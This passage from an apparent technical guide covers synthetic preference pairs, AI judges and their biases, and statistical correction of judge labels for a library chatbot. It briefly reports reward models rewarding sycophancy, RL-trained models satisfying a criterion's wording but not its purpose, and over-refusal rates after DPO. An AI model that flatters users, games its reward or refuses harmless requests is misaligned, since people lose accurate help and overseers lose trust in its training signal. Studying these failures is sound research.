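When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of aspects with general phrases such as "good response", one reward model's accuracy on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. They also tried starting from an existing good answer and having the model write only a worse one, which raised accuracy on two of the three datasets and saved a step. This variant would suit the library well because the enquiry desk has years of careful replies. Once staff have removed the personal details, each reply could serve as the better answer in a pair.

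For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues degraded a good answer step by step. For the birthday question, the first degraded answer could confirm that the sister has reservations, the second could add their subject, and the third could give the titles. With the original, that makes four answers in a known order, or six pairs. These answers would also cover every level of the library's first criterion. But each step has to make the answer worse in the intended respect, and neighbouring answers may differ so little that the pair is hardly worth training on.

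Shen and colleagues built their four reward models on different language models, of which only Gemma 2B has public weights. The accuracies of the Gemma 2B reward model show how the methods compare when a team has only synthetic pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the training pairs | Question answering | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 60.1% | 86.3% | 70.7% |
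| RMBoost | 56.9% | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| RLCD | 55.9% | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary answers labelled by a judge | 51.2% | 60.9% | 62.5% |

RMBoost and RLCD, the two methods that order answers by construction, performed similarly. Across all four reward models, RMBoost did better than RLCD in seven of the 12 combinations and worse in four, and it used about 30% more tokens. Neither matched the original datasets. On question answering and summaries, where people had supplied the original labels, RMBoost fell short by 2.3 to 7.0 percentage points. The gap was often larger on general instructions, but that dataset, UltraFeedback, contains ratings from GPT-4, so the gap there does not measure the distance from human judgement. Adding RMBoost's pairs to the original ones raised accuracy in all 12 combinations, which mainly helps teams that already have labels.

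### Wrong labels and unnatural answers

Ordering answers by construction reduces labelling errors, but an instruction to write a bad answer can produce one that no model would give by itself. Shen and colleagues describe this trade-off with a weight:

$$\beta = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{P_{\text{human}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $l$ is the label. Training on synthetic pairs amounts to training on human-labelled pairs in which each pair is weighted by $\beta$. Ideally, $\beta$ is 1 for every pair.

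If 99% of people would prefer one of two ordinary answers, and a judge gets 10% of its labels wrong, the judge produces the unpopular label with probability $0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.108$. People would produce it with probability 0.01, so $\beta$ is 10.8. The mistake counts almost eleven times as much as it would in human data, which is why errors on clear cases do the most damage.

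For RMBoost, the weight is

$$\beta = \frac{P(l)}{P_{\text{human}}(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)} \times \frac{P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $I$ is the instruction for changing the first answer. The second fraction compares how likely the model is to write $y_2$ under that instruction with how likely it is to write it normally. If the instruction makes a strange answer 50 times as likely, the fraction is 50. By Shen and colleagues' measurements, the typical weight was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD, perhaps because RMBoost edits an ordinary answer.

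Their analysis cancels the first fraction, which is reasonable only if the model did as instructed. If the model was told to make an answer worse but accidentally improved it, few people would agree with the label, so the denominator would be close to zero and the weight would be as large as for a judge's mistake. Constructed pairs can therefore have wrong labels too, and there are no judge's scores to help identify the doubtful ones.

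Unnatural answers cause another problem when a team trains a model directly on the pairs. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Steering Optimization* that such training lowers the probability of the worse answer, which has little effect if the model would almost never have written it. They trained a separate generator whose worse answers resemble the model's ordinary ones. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters won 20.6% of comparisons before this training, 29.5% after training on pairs from contrasting principles, and 35.0% with the improved generator. The model and benchmark are now dated, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It is another reason to train a correction model on pairs whose flawed answers come from the upstream model itself.

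### Relabelling public datasets for one value

Public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of paired answers from models. Their labels record which answer someone preferred overall, so a team cannot use them directly as labels for a specific value such as privacy or candour. But it can keep the answers and relabel them for that value.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did this for 66 values that they drew from Anthropic's constitution. They took 334,610 English-language pairs from six public datasets, with no more than one pair per prompt. For each pair and each value, the model Qwen3.6-27B had to choose answer A, answer B or neither. Liu and colleagues used the probabilities behind its choice and counted a pair as relevant to a value $V$ if

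$$|p_V(A) - p_V(B)| \geq 0.5$$

If the model gave A a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.15, the difference would be 0.55 and the pair would pass. If it gave A 0.45, B 0.05 and "neither" the rest, the difference would be 0.40 and the pair would fail, even though A is nine times as likely as B. The rule removes pairs where the value gives little basis for choosing between the answers, but it still depends on how reliable the judge is.

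About 82% of the pairs were relevant to at least one value, and many were relevant to several. Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to at most one value, maximizing relevance while giving every value the same number of pairs. This gave them 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. They dropped the other 17 values because the public data didn't cover them well enough.

The 17 dropped values are not a fixed limit for a smaller team. Liu and colleagues chose 4,000 pairs and 49 values as a compromise, and each value had to share the data with the others. With only three values, the librarians could use every relevant pair for each and would need about a million judgements instead of 22 million. The list of 66 values includes acknowledging uncertainty and presenting several sides of a contested issue, which are close to two of the library's values. Its nearest equivalent to privacy is consideration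 for third parties, which is much broader, and few people ask a general chatbot about a neighbour's library loans. Relabelling might therefore supply data for the first two values, but the librarians would probably have to generate the privacy examples.

Liu and colleagues also generated data for all 66 values. For each value, Qwen3.6-27B proposed 100 areas of conversation and wrote varied questions for each area. It then answered the questions under an instruction to put the value above everything else. After filtering for quality and adherence to the value, each set contained 5,000 prompts, each with one good answer. This data can train a model to imitate good answers, but a correction model or an inspector also needs flawed ones.

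The same team used opposite instructions, much as RLCD does, to generate up to 1,000 answers for and 1,000 against each value, though for a different purpose. This method depends on the model being willing to write the bad answer, so Liu and colleagues excluded values for which it would refuse, such as declining to help with dangerous weapons. A base model like Falcon-40B rarely refuses, but a team using a newer, aligned generator may have to check that its "bad" answers are not refusals.

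Training on either kind of data moved models towards the chosen value, closing on average 26% to 42% of the gap between the starting model's score and full adherence. Training on one value also changed others, which matters when a module is meant to instil several. These figures should be read with the same caution as Padhi and colleagues' results for IBM's guidelines, because Qwen3.6-27B labelled the pairs, wrote the synthetic answers and judged the trained models.

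### Checking the data before training

Synthetic pairs often differ in length as well as in the intended value. In the library's example, the corrected answer has 50 words and the first answer has 14. Thousands of such pairs could teach a module to write longer answers while teaching it little about privacy. Shen and colleagues found that the better answer was longer in most pairs from both RLCD and RMBoost, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in human data.

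To detect this, the librarians can count how often the better answer is the longer one. If it is longer in 90% of pairs, a rule that ignores the content and always picks the longer answer would order 90% of them correctly. They could repair the birthday example by adding the advice about a gift receipt and the offer of suggestions to the first answer. The two answers would then be similar in length and helpfulness, and would differ mainly in whether they reveal the subject.

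Kim and colleagues handled length with a filter. They kept a pair if the better answer was longer than the worse one, or if its length exceeded

$$M - \frac{S}{2}$$

where $M$ is the average length of the answers and $S$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the lengths vary. With an average of 400 characters and a standard deviation of 200, the limit is 300. A better answer of 320 characters stays even if the worse one has 500, while a better answer of 120 characters stays only if the worse one is shorter still. The aim was to remove very short answers, which were often failures of generation, without teaching the reward model that longer is always better. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.5%. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 59.4%.

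Filtering made much less difference to RMBoost. Shen and colleagues had a judge check the finished pairs, and skipping that check lowered performance by at most 1.2 points. The two methods probably differ because RMBoost changes one answer into another, whereas ALMoST relies on a general rule about which models give better answers, and individual answers can be exceptions. A team that builds its pairs carefully may therefore need less filtering.

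Filters can also remove answers that express the chosen value. Kim and colleagues discarded answers containing phrases such as "I don't know", which made sense for general helpfulness. For the library's principle of admitting uncertainty, that rule would discard many of the best answers. Before applying a filter, the librarians should read a sample of the answers it would remove.

Tone needs a separate check because a word count will not detect it. The librarians could write a few dozen test answers that are either friendly but break the privacy principle, such as "Of course, I'd be delighted to help! Your sister has reserved two books on roses", or curt but keep it, such as "No. I don't discuss other readers' accounts". An inspector trained on the data should give the curt answers higher privacy scores. If it scores the friendly ones higher, the pairs have probably trained it to reward politeness.

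Narrow topic coverage is easy to miss because each question looks fine when read alone. Ngweta and colleagues use generated questions as examples for generating later ones, so an early skew toward one subject can grow. Their tests suggest that coverage matters, since on a public set of harmful questions in 14 categories, their modules did well in the four categories that matched their training values and less well in the others.

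The librarians could draw 200 generated questions at random, sort them by subject and compare the mix with the enquiry desk's records. If half concern family members and none concern employers or the police, the librarians need new seed topics. Removing near-duplicates also helps, and Kim and colleagues discarded questions that overlapped heavily with earlier ones. A stricter test is to leave one subject, such as requests from employers, out of the training data and check whether the module still protects privacy on that subject.

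A generator that misinterprets the principle is the hardest fault to find by counting. Ngweta and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a generator that can interpret the principles correctly from the demonstrations, and that writing those demonstrations may require subject experts. If the generator interpreted "privacy" to mean that the library should say as little as possible, it would rewrite answers about opening hours and public events to give less information. The resulting pairs would be wrong even though they were consistent and fluent.

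The module never trains on the critiques, but they are useful here because they show what the generator marked as wrong. A complaint about opening hours, for example, reveals the misreading. The librarians can also count how often the critiques mention each criterion and how often a critique approves the first answer. If none do, the generator has not learned from the unchanged demonstration.

Some generated prompts are faulty because the model writes as itself instead of as the user. Liu and colleagues used another model to find 1,240 test prompts in which the user's text contained a refusal, a disclaimer or the generating model's own deliberations. They replaced 952 of these prompts and dropped the rest. In a small dataset, a search for phrases such as "as an AI language model" would catch many such cases, but somebody would need to check the matches, since users sometimes quote these phrases.

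Finally, two librarians could each label 100 randomly chosen pairs without seeing which answer is supposed to be better, which takes a few hours. If they agree with each other but disagree with the intended order in 10 of the 100 pairs, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 5% and 18%. The individual mistakes are more useful than the percentage. Unrelated mistakes might justify a filter, but if they all reflect the same misunderstanding, the principle or a demonstration needs rewriting and the pairs should be generated again.

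## Having a model judge the answers

In the birthday example, the librarians knew which answer was better because the generator wrote the second one to fix the first. Many useful pairs don't come with a known better answer. If the librarians ask the upstream model a reader's question twice, either answer could be the more discreet. Without labellers, they need a judge model, which receives the question, both answers and the written principles, and picks the better answer.

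In the notation of the Bradley-Terry model, the judge replaces the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ with the probability that a model does:

$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) identifies two open questions about using a model in place of human judges: how well its judgements match theirs, and how its bias affects what the trained model learns. The librarians also need to know how well the judgements match their own policy, which may differ from what most people would prefer.

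### The procedure of Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful answers. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. In place of labels for harm, they used about ten principles, chosen in what they call a fairly ad hoc way.

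In the first phase of the procedure, a model answers prompts, criticises its own answers and revises them, and the developers train the original model to imitate the revisions. In the second phase, the trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model then reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), in a text that ends with "The answer is:". The developers look up the probability the feedback model gives to each letter coming next.

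Those probabilities become the label. Suppose the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest going to other continuations. Scaled to add up to one, they are 0.75 and 0.25. A reward model can learn from this soft label $p$ with a small change to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d), \qquad d = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, so for $p = 0.75$ the best difference in scores is about 1.1. If the label were just "A is better", the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so a doubtful case would push the scores apart as hard as a clear one.

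The developers then train a reward model on the labelled pairs and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. A team that wants a separate module can skip the reinforcement learning and train a correction model or an inspector on the labelled pairs.

For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. They also hoped to get rid of evasive answers and to save time by not having to collect new labels whenever they changed the objective.

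### AI feedback compared with human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared a system whose reward model was trained on an existing language model's preferences with one trained on human preferences. The two performed comparably on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

Two further results are useful to a team with little money. The labelling model didn't have to be larger than the model being trained. Even when both were the same model at the same stage of training, reinforcement learning on its labels improved on the version that had only imitated examples. Lee and colleagues also left out the reward model and had an existing language model score answers during training, which worked better than their standard procedure.

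These models are now three years old, and today's judges are stronger. The tasks limit how widely the result applies more than the models' age does. Many people roughly agree on what makes a good summary or a harmless reply, and the comparison measured success by general human preference. It gives little indication of how well a judge would apply an unusual rule about borrowing records.

According to Lambert, judge models now also evaluate finished models and, for tasks where no program can check the answer, supply rewards based on rubrics (lists of written criteria). A team can ask the judge for one overall verdict or for a separate score on each criterion.

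### One score for a whole charter

For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave their judge, Qwen3-32B, the full text of the Swiss AI Charter, a question and an answer. They asked it to give the answer one overall score from 1 to 9, without thinking or explaining.

A single digit is a coarse measure, and many answers would tie. So they used the probabilities of all nine digits and calculated the average. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is

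$$0.2 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 = 7.1$$

Another answer might also get 7 as its most likely digit but average 6.8, and the two would no longer tie.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the judge on the deliberately degraded answers from the previous stage, whose correct order they knew. Comparing answers in pairs recovered the order slightly better than scoring them one at a time, but it takes many more judgements, since 15 answers to one question make 105 pairs. They therefore scored every answer once and compared only the five best with one another, which for 15 answers would take 15 scores and 10 comparisons. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had also written the degraded answers, so the check shows that its judgements agree with its own way of making answers worse.

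The team used this judge and the Charter only for about 73,000 controversial prompts, because it argued that existing reward models don't account for the values of a particular population. It scored about 380,000 uncontroversial prompts with a ready-made reward model. Qwen3-32B also sorted the prompts into the two groups. It agreed with human labels on 73% of a test set of 800 items, and the human labelers were unanimous on only 52% of them. If a prompt about drug policy were wrongly sorted as uncontroversial, its answers would be scored for general quality without using the Charter.

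The Charter's clauses are numbered so that the judge can tie its assessment to particular passages, but a judge that is allowed to give only a score cannot cite them. A score of 4 out of 9, for example, does not show whether the answer was rude, inaccurate or too willing to give legal advice.

### Separate scores and their weights

Gaebler and colleagues kept the reasons apart. For each answer, a judge scored the 89 criteria in use one by one. For 86 of them it saw worked examples of correct grading, and it had to name the evidence before giving a level. The other three needed a comparison with the model's answer to an altered prompt, as with sycophancy. The scores form a list $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is their weighted sum:

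$$r(x,y) = \beta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \beta_2\phi_2(x,y) + \dots + \beta_{89}\,\phi_{89}(x,y)$$

The library's version is small enough to work out by hand. Take three answers to the brother who wants to know what his sister has reserved. One tells him that the books are about roses, one refuses and stops there, and one withholds the information but suggests a gift receipt. The four privacy criteria can't separate the last two, because the refusal has a good reason and both answers score 0 on every row. The librarians therefore add a criterion for how far the answer helps with the reader's task, from 0 to 2, where higher is better. They give revealing another person's library use a weight of −3 and helping a weight of +1:

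| Answer | Reveals (−3) | Helps (+1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the subject of the reservations | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Refuses and stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withholds it and suggests a gift receipt | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gift-receipt answer scores highest. If the librarians weakened the first weight to −0.5, the answer about roses would also score 1, and at any weaker weight the roses answer would rank first. With separate scores, the librarians can see this in the table and decide whether they want that ranking.

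Weights can come from the developers, from human preferences or from a model. Gaebler and colleagues used the models' rankings by the full constitution. For each ranking, they asked a model for the best of several answers, removed it and asked again until the order was complete. About 800 such rankings supplied the weights, through a formula that extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two answers:

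$$P(y_i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The sum is over the answers not yet chosen. With the rewards in the table, the gift-receipt answer has a 73% chance of being chosen first, the bare refusal 27% and the answer about roses 0.5%. Fitting means finding the weights that make the observed rankings most probable.

Weights fitted this way inherit the ranking model's inclinations, and they revealed that Gemma 3 12B was rewarding sycophancy. To correct this, Gaebler and colleagues tried changing individual weights by hand. They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not get negative weights and undesirable ones could not get positive weights, so the rankings determined only how much each criterion counted.

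To test the effect, the researchers took a set of candidate answers for each training prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained an adapter on the chosen answers. Each new setting of the weights led to a different selection and a different adapter. The scores stayed the same, so the answers didn't have to be judged again when a priority changed.

The adapters changed behaviour in the intended direction. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved the models' answers to political questions across a range about as wide as the range among existing models. The shift also appeared on seven topics absent from training, including abortion and climate. A stronger penalty on sycophancy reduced the gap between the ratings a model gave the same text when the user liked it and when they disliked it. Some of the gap remained, partly because a single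 grading pass is imprecise. If the more sycophantic answer gets the lower sycophancy score by mistake, even the heaviest penalty cannot help.

Another experiment tested the effect of biased preference labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name, and Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, even when those models recommended films instead of jobs. Models trained with the weighted criteria hardly changed. One criterion covered treating men and women differently, but none recorded which sex an answer favoured, so the reward could do little to favour stereotypical answers.

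That protection comes from what the criteria leave out, but they can also leave out something important, as the library's first four rows left out helpfulness. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that they selected from fixed sets of answers. A model under reinforcement learning writes new answers and is rewarded for higher-scoring ones, so it may find answers that satisfy the wording of a criterion but miss its purpose.

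Judging each criterion separately requires more judgements. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades. For the library, scoring both answers in 5,000 pairs on five criteria would take 50,000 short judgements, compared with 5,000 overall verdicts. An overall verdict can also reflect qualities missing from the written criteria. For a module meant to instil a few chosen values, though, separate scores are probably worth the extra computation, because a wrong label can be traced to a particular criterion or weight.

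If a rule must never give way, it may be better to apply it first than to give it a weight. In some settings, Gaebler and colleagues kept only the answers that scored best on one criterion, then used the other criteria to choose among them. The librarians could treat revealing another reader's records this way, so that no amount of helpfulness could outweigh a breach.

### Biases and how to check for them

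*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) reviews the evidence on judges' reliability. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found the biases mentioned earlier, related to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge wrote it.

The standard check for position bias is to ask the judge about every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs out of 100, always picks the first one shown in 26, and always picks the second one shown in 4, then its verdict depended on position in 30 pairs. The team can discard those pairs or count them as ties. If the judge gives probabilities, the team can average the two runs. For example, if answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it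 comes second, its average is 0.65 and answer B's is 0.35. The difference of 0.30 is below the threshold of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues set when they relabelled public data.

Asking the judge again with the answers in the same order would not expose position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same result each time. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 evaluation by Norman and colleagues in which two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for consistency between repeated runs and still had a severe position bias.

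Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal a preference for length either, because it doesn't change how long they are. To test for that preference, the librarians could copy 50 answers and add two or three sentences that add no information to each copy. The padded copy contains the same information about other readers as the original, so a judge applying the first privacy criterion should give both the same score.

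A judge's bias toward its own answers matters most when the two answers come from different sources. If the generator wrote both the flawed answer and the correction, there is no obvious reason for this bias to favour either. If the librarians collect real answers from the upstream model and have the generator correct them, the generator may rate its own corrections too highly when it also acts as judge. Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk, although models trained on similar data may share preferences. The librarians could also include some corrections that a person has deliberately spoiled and check whether the judge still prefers them.

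A judge can pass all these checks and still miss weaknesses in the substance of an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the committee that marks the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, using papers written by several language models. GPT-4o received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave every paper a higher mark than the committee did. The two largely agreed on style and language, but the committee listed weaknesses in law and logic that GPT-4o mostly overlooked.

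A judge that was equally generous to every answer would still rank them in the same order. Apertus's training used such a ranking, converting each score into the share of ten reference answers that scored no higher. A judge that overlooks substance is a more serious problem, because it will rank a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy right one. This evidence comes from one examination and a model from 2024, but the pattern is worth testing for in any field where an answer can sound correct but be wrong. The librarians' example is the reply that withholds a neighbour's titles but mentions that he reads about bankruptcy.

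### An audit of how the labels arose

When a judge gives only a verdict, a doubtful label is hard to investigate. Lyu and Rahmani tried recording every step. In their method, a language model fills in a form about the prompt and each answer, and fixed rules, not the model, then determine which answer is better.

The form has ten entries. Six describe the prompt, including its topic, whether it asks for a method and whether it asks for ordered steps. Four describe the answer, including whether it is mainly a refusal and whether it gives useful information. Eight handwritten rules turn a completed form into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the higher-ranking verdict is preferred. If no rule applies to an answer, or the verdicts tie, the pair gets no label.

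In one pair, the prompt asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One answer discusses the contrast and the other declines. The topic is labeled harmless on the form, so the first answer counts as helpful compliance and the second as an unjustified refusal. Anyone who disagrees can say whether the mistake is in the topic label, the description of an answer, a rule or the ranking.

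A program confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts could apply to the same form, and the stored records reproduced all 465 labels without another call to the model. These checks did not test whether the model, Llama-3.3-70B, had filled in the forms correctly, so Lyu and Rahmani compared its entries for 200 prompts with those of six human raters. The model produced a usable form for 192 of the prompts. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where it wrote refusals or offers of support instead. More than a third of this sensitive group was therefore missing, despite the overall success rate of 96%.

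The model agreed with the raters in 93.7% of cases on whether a prompt asked for a method, but in only 76.4% on whether it asked for ordered steps. In all 43 errors on that second question, the model marked a request for steps where the raters had marked none. On a sensitive topic, this error can reverse a label, so that a useful answer to a student's question is labelled harmful compliance and a refusal is labelled justified.

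Lyu and Rahmani then had the same model judge the answers directly, under nearly the same policy, with the rules summarised in plain sentences. The judge reversed the earlier label on 93 of the 443 pairs (21%) where both methods gave a preference, and nobody established which labels were right.

The difference carried over into training. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO five times on each set of labels. On 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the models refused 40.5% of the time when trained on the rule-based labels and 45.6% when trained on the judge's. On 655 toxic prompts, the rates were 85.0% and 84.8%, too close to tell apart. However, the rule-based method had selected the pairs, and the pattern search used to detect refusals does not measure the quality of the other answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the labelling procedure matters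 than that rules are better than a judge.

Lyu and Rahmani cite a study relevant to any module meant to prevent harm. In it, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that judges of harmfulness could perform close to chance on data from red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Such prompts and answers differ from the ones on which people usually test judges. A high score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that the library's judge can handle a reader who claims to be a police officer, or one who asks for the neighbour's loans in the form of a crossword clue. The librarians would have to test it on such questions separately.

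### Popular answers and chosen values

Studies of model judges often measure them against human preferences. Many readers would probably prefer the friendly answer about roses, which solves the brother's problem, to the one that keeps his sister's reservations private. The library has chosen the second answer, so a judge that predicted readers' preferences perfectly would label this pair wrongly.

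Suppose the library's principle and the popular choice coincide in 900 of 1,000 pairs. A judge that follows popular taste will agree with the principle in 90% of the pairs, but it will be wrong in the other 100, which are the ones for which the library needed a principle. Gaebler and colleagues make a related point about their own reward. For Gemma and Qwen, its rankings of answers to harmful requests matched those of existing reward models about as closely as those models' rankings matched one another. They found this reassuring but caution that closer agreement is not always desirable, because reward models trained on preferences can favour flattery.

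A better test is to ask people whether an answer follows a given principle. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this to check the judge they used for a method in which a model revises its own answers at inference time. They chose principles that developers had not trained into the models, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or including a historical parallel from outside the West. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored how well each answer followed each principle from 1 to 5, and 50 participants scored answers by the same principles.

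Bell and colleagues report how far apart the scores were on average, and how often two raters agreed on whether an answer violated a principle, which they defined as a score of 1 or 2. They used two sets of principles, named after the datasets that supplied the prompts:

| Set of principles | Average difference, two people | Average difference, judge and person | Agreement on violations, two people | Agreement on violations, judge and person |
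|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.94 | 1.03 | 85% | 89% |
| SafeRLHF | 1.09 | 0.71 | 80% | 81% |

By three of the four comparisons, the judge agreed more closely with the participants than they did with one another. This is encouraging for teams with unusual values, since neither set of principles describes what people generally like in an answer. But the closer agreement may come partly from the judge avoiding extreme scores, which can make it look more reliable than any single person. If two people give an answer 3 and 5, a judge that gives it 4 is one point from each of them, while they are two points apart.

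Agreement on violations needs similar care when violations are rare. Suppose people and the judge each find a violation in 10% of answers. Two raters who assigned their verdicts at random in these proportions would agree in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

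Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the observed agreement were 89%, kappa would be $(0.89 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge and a person would agree on fewer than half of the answers that either marked as a violation.

The most informative test for the library would focus on conflicts between helpfulness and caution. The librarians could write 50 pairs of answers in which the more obliging answer breaks the privacy principle and 50 in which refusing would be needless, label them according to their own policy, and show each pair to the judge in both orders. They should keep the results for the two groups separate. A judge that gets 20 of the first group and 48 of the second right has an overall accuracy of 68%, but its accuracy on privacy is only 40%, which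 is worse than chance, so the librarians should not let it label the privacy data.

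## Correcting automatic labels with a small human sample

A judge that fails on the privacy pairs may do better on candour and evenness but still favour longer answers. The librarians can use it for those two values if they label a few hundred pairs themselves, measure how much its labels differ from theirs, and subtract the difference.

Correcting a judge's scores for length with a formula needs no human labels, but it can make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), length correlated strongly with people's scores on one collection of summaries (0.79), and removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. The same correction helped on another test, where the human labels did not share that preference. A team cannot tell whether the correction will help without some human labels.

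### What a label costs

*JudgeLM* (2023), which trained smaller models as judges, spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Model prices have fallen since, so a similar judgement probably costs less today.

The cost of a human label depends on wages and on how long each pair takes to judge. If a librarian costs $30 an hour and judges 30 pairs an hour, each label costs $1. For $400, a project could then buy either 400 human labels, which would take about 13 hours, or 10,000 model labels at the 2023 price.

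### Subtracting the judge's error

The correction is easiest to follow for a win rate. Suppose a judge compares 10,000 of the module's answers with the upstream model's originals and favours the module in 70% of cases. On another 400 comparisons, drawn at random from the same kind of questions, the judge favours the module in 72% and people favour it in 60%. The judge is therefore 12 points too generous on this sample, and the corrected win rate is

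$$70\% - (72\% - 60\%) = 58\%$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets of comparisons.

To find the uncertainty, suppose the judge wrongly favours the module in 16% of pairs and wrongly favours the original in 4%, which gives the difference of 12 points. Counting these errors as +1 and −1, and correct judgements as 0, the variance of the error is $0.16 + 0.04 - 0.12^2 = 0.1856$. The standard error of the corrected rate is then

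$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1856}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so more judge labels would hardly help. The 400 human labels alone would give 60% with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40/400}$, or about 2.45 points. Matching the precision of the corrected rate with human labels alone would take about 495 of them. The judge's 10,000 labels are therefore worth only about 95 extra human ones, which cost less than a quarter as much at the prices above.

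A team can do somewhat better by giving the judge less weight:

$$\hat p = 60\% + \lambda\,(70\% - 72\%)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. In this example the best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 58.8% with a standard error of 2.0 points. Using the judge then improves precision about as much as adding 190 human labels would.

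Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller.

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) examines 5,360 comparisons in which people preferred one version of GPT-4 about 76% of the time. A model's labels agreed with human ones only 68.34% of the time. If that rate holds for these comparisons, always choosing GPT-4 would match people more often than the model's labels do. The judge's error would then have a variance of at least 0.216, compared with 0.182 for the human labels, so the full correction would be less precise than the human labels alone. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from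 Preference Data* (2026), the judge's prediction is instead one input to a fitted model, which should learn to ignore it when it is uninformative.

### Why mixing the labels does not work

For training data, the tempting shortcut is to add the human labels to the judge's and train on everything. Take a type of question on which the librarians would choose the more candid answer 90% of the time, but the judge chooses it only 50% of the time. With 10,000 judge labels and 400 human ones, the mixture favours the candid answer in

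$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.50 + 400 \times 0.90}{10{,}400} \approx 51.5\%$$

of cases. A model trained on this mixture would learn almost no preference for candour. With 100,000 judge labels, the figure would fall to 50.2%, so collecting more automatic data makes the human labels count for less. Subtracting the judge's error gives $50\% - (50\% - 90\%) = 90\%$, however many automatic labels there are.

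### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. Let $\ell_i(z)$ be the loss on pair $i$ with label $z$, let $\hat z_i$ be the judge's label, and let $z_i$ be the human one. The loss on $N$ judge-labelled pairs is

$$L_{\text{judge}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i)$$

The judge also labels the $n$ pairs that people have labelled. On those pairs, the team can calculate how much the loss changes when the judge's label replaces the human one:

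$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

The debiased loss is $L_{\text{judge}} - B$. If both sets of pairs come from the same source, every weight $w_j$ is 1, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat z)] - \big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(z)]\big) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(z)]$$

This is the loss the team would have had if humans had labeled every pair. The same subtraction works for any loss that averages over examples, including an inspector's loss.

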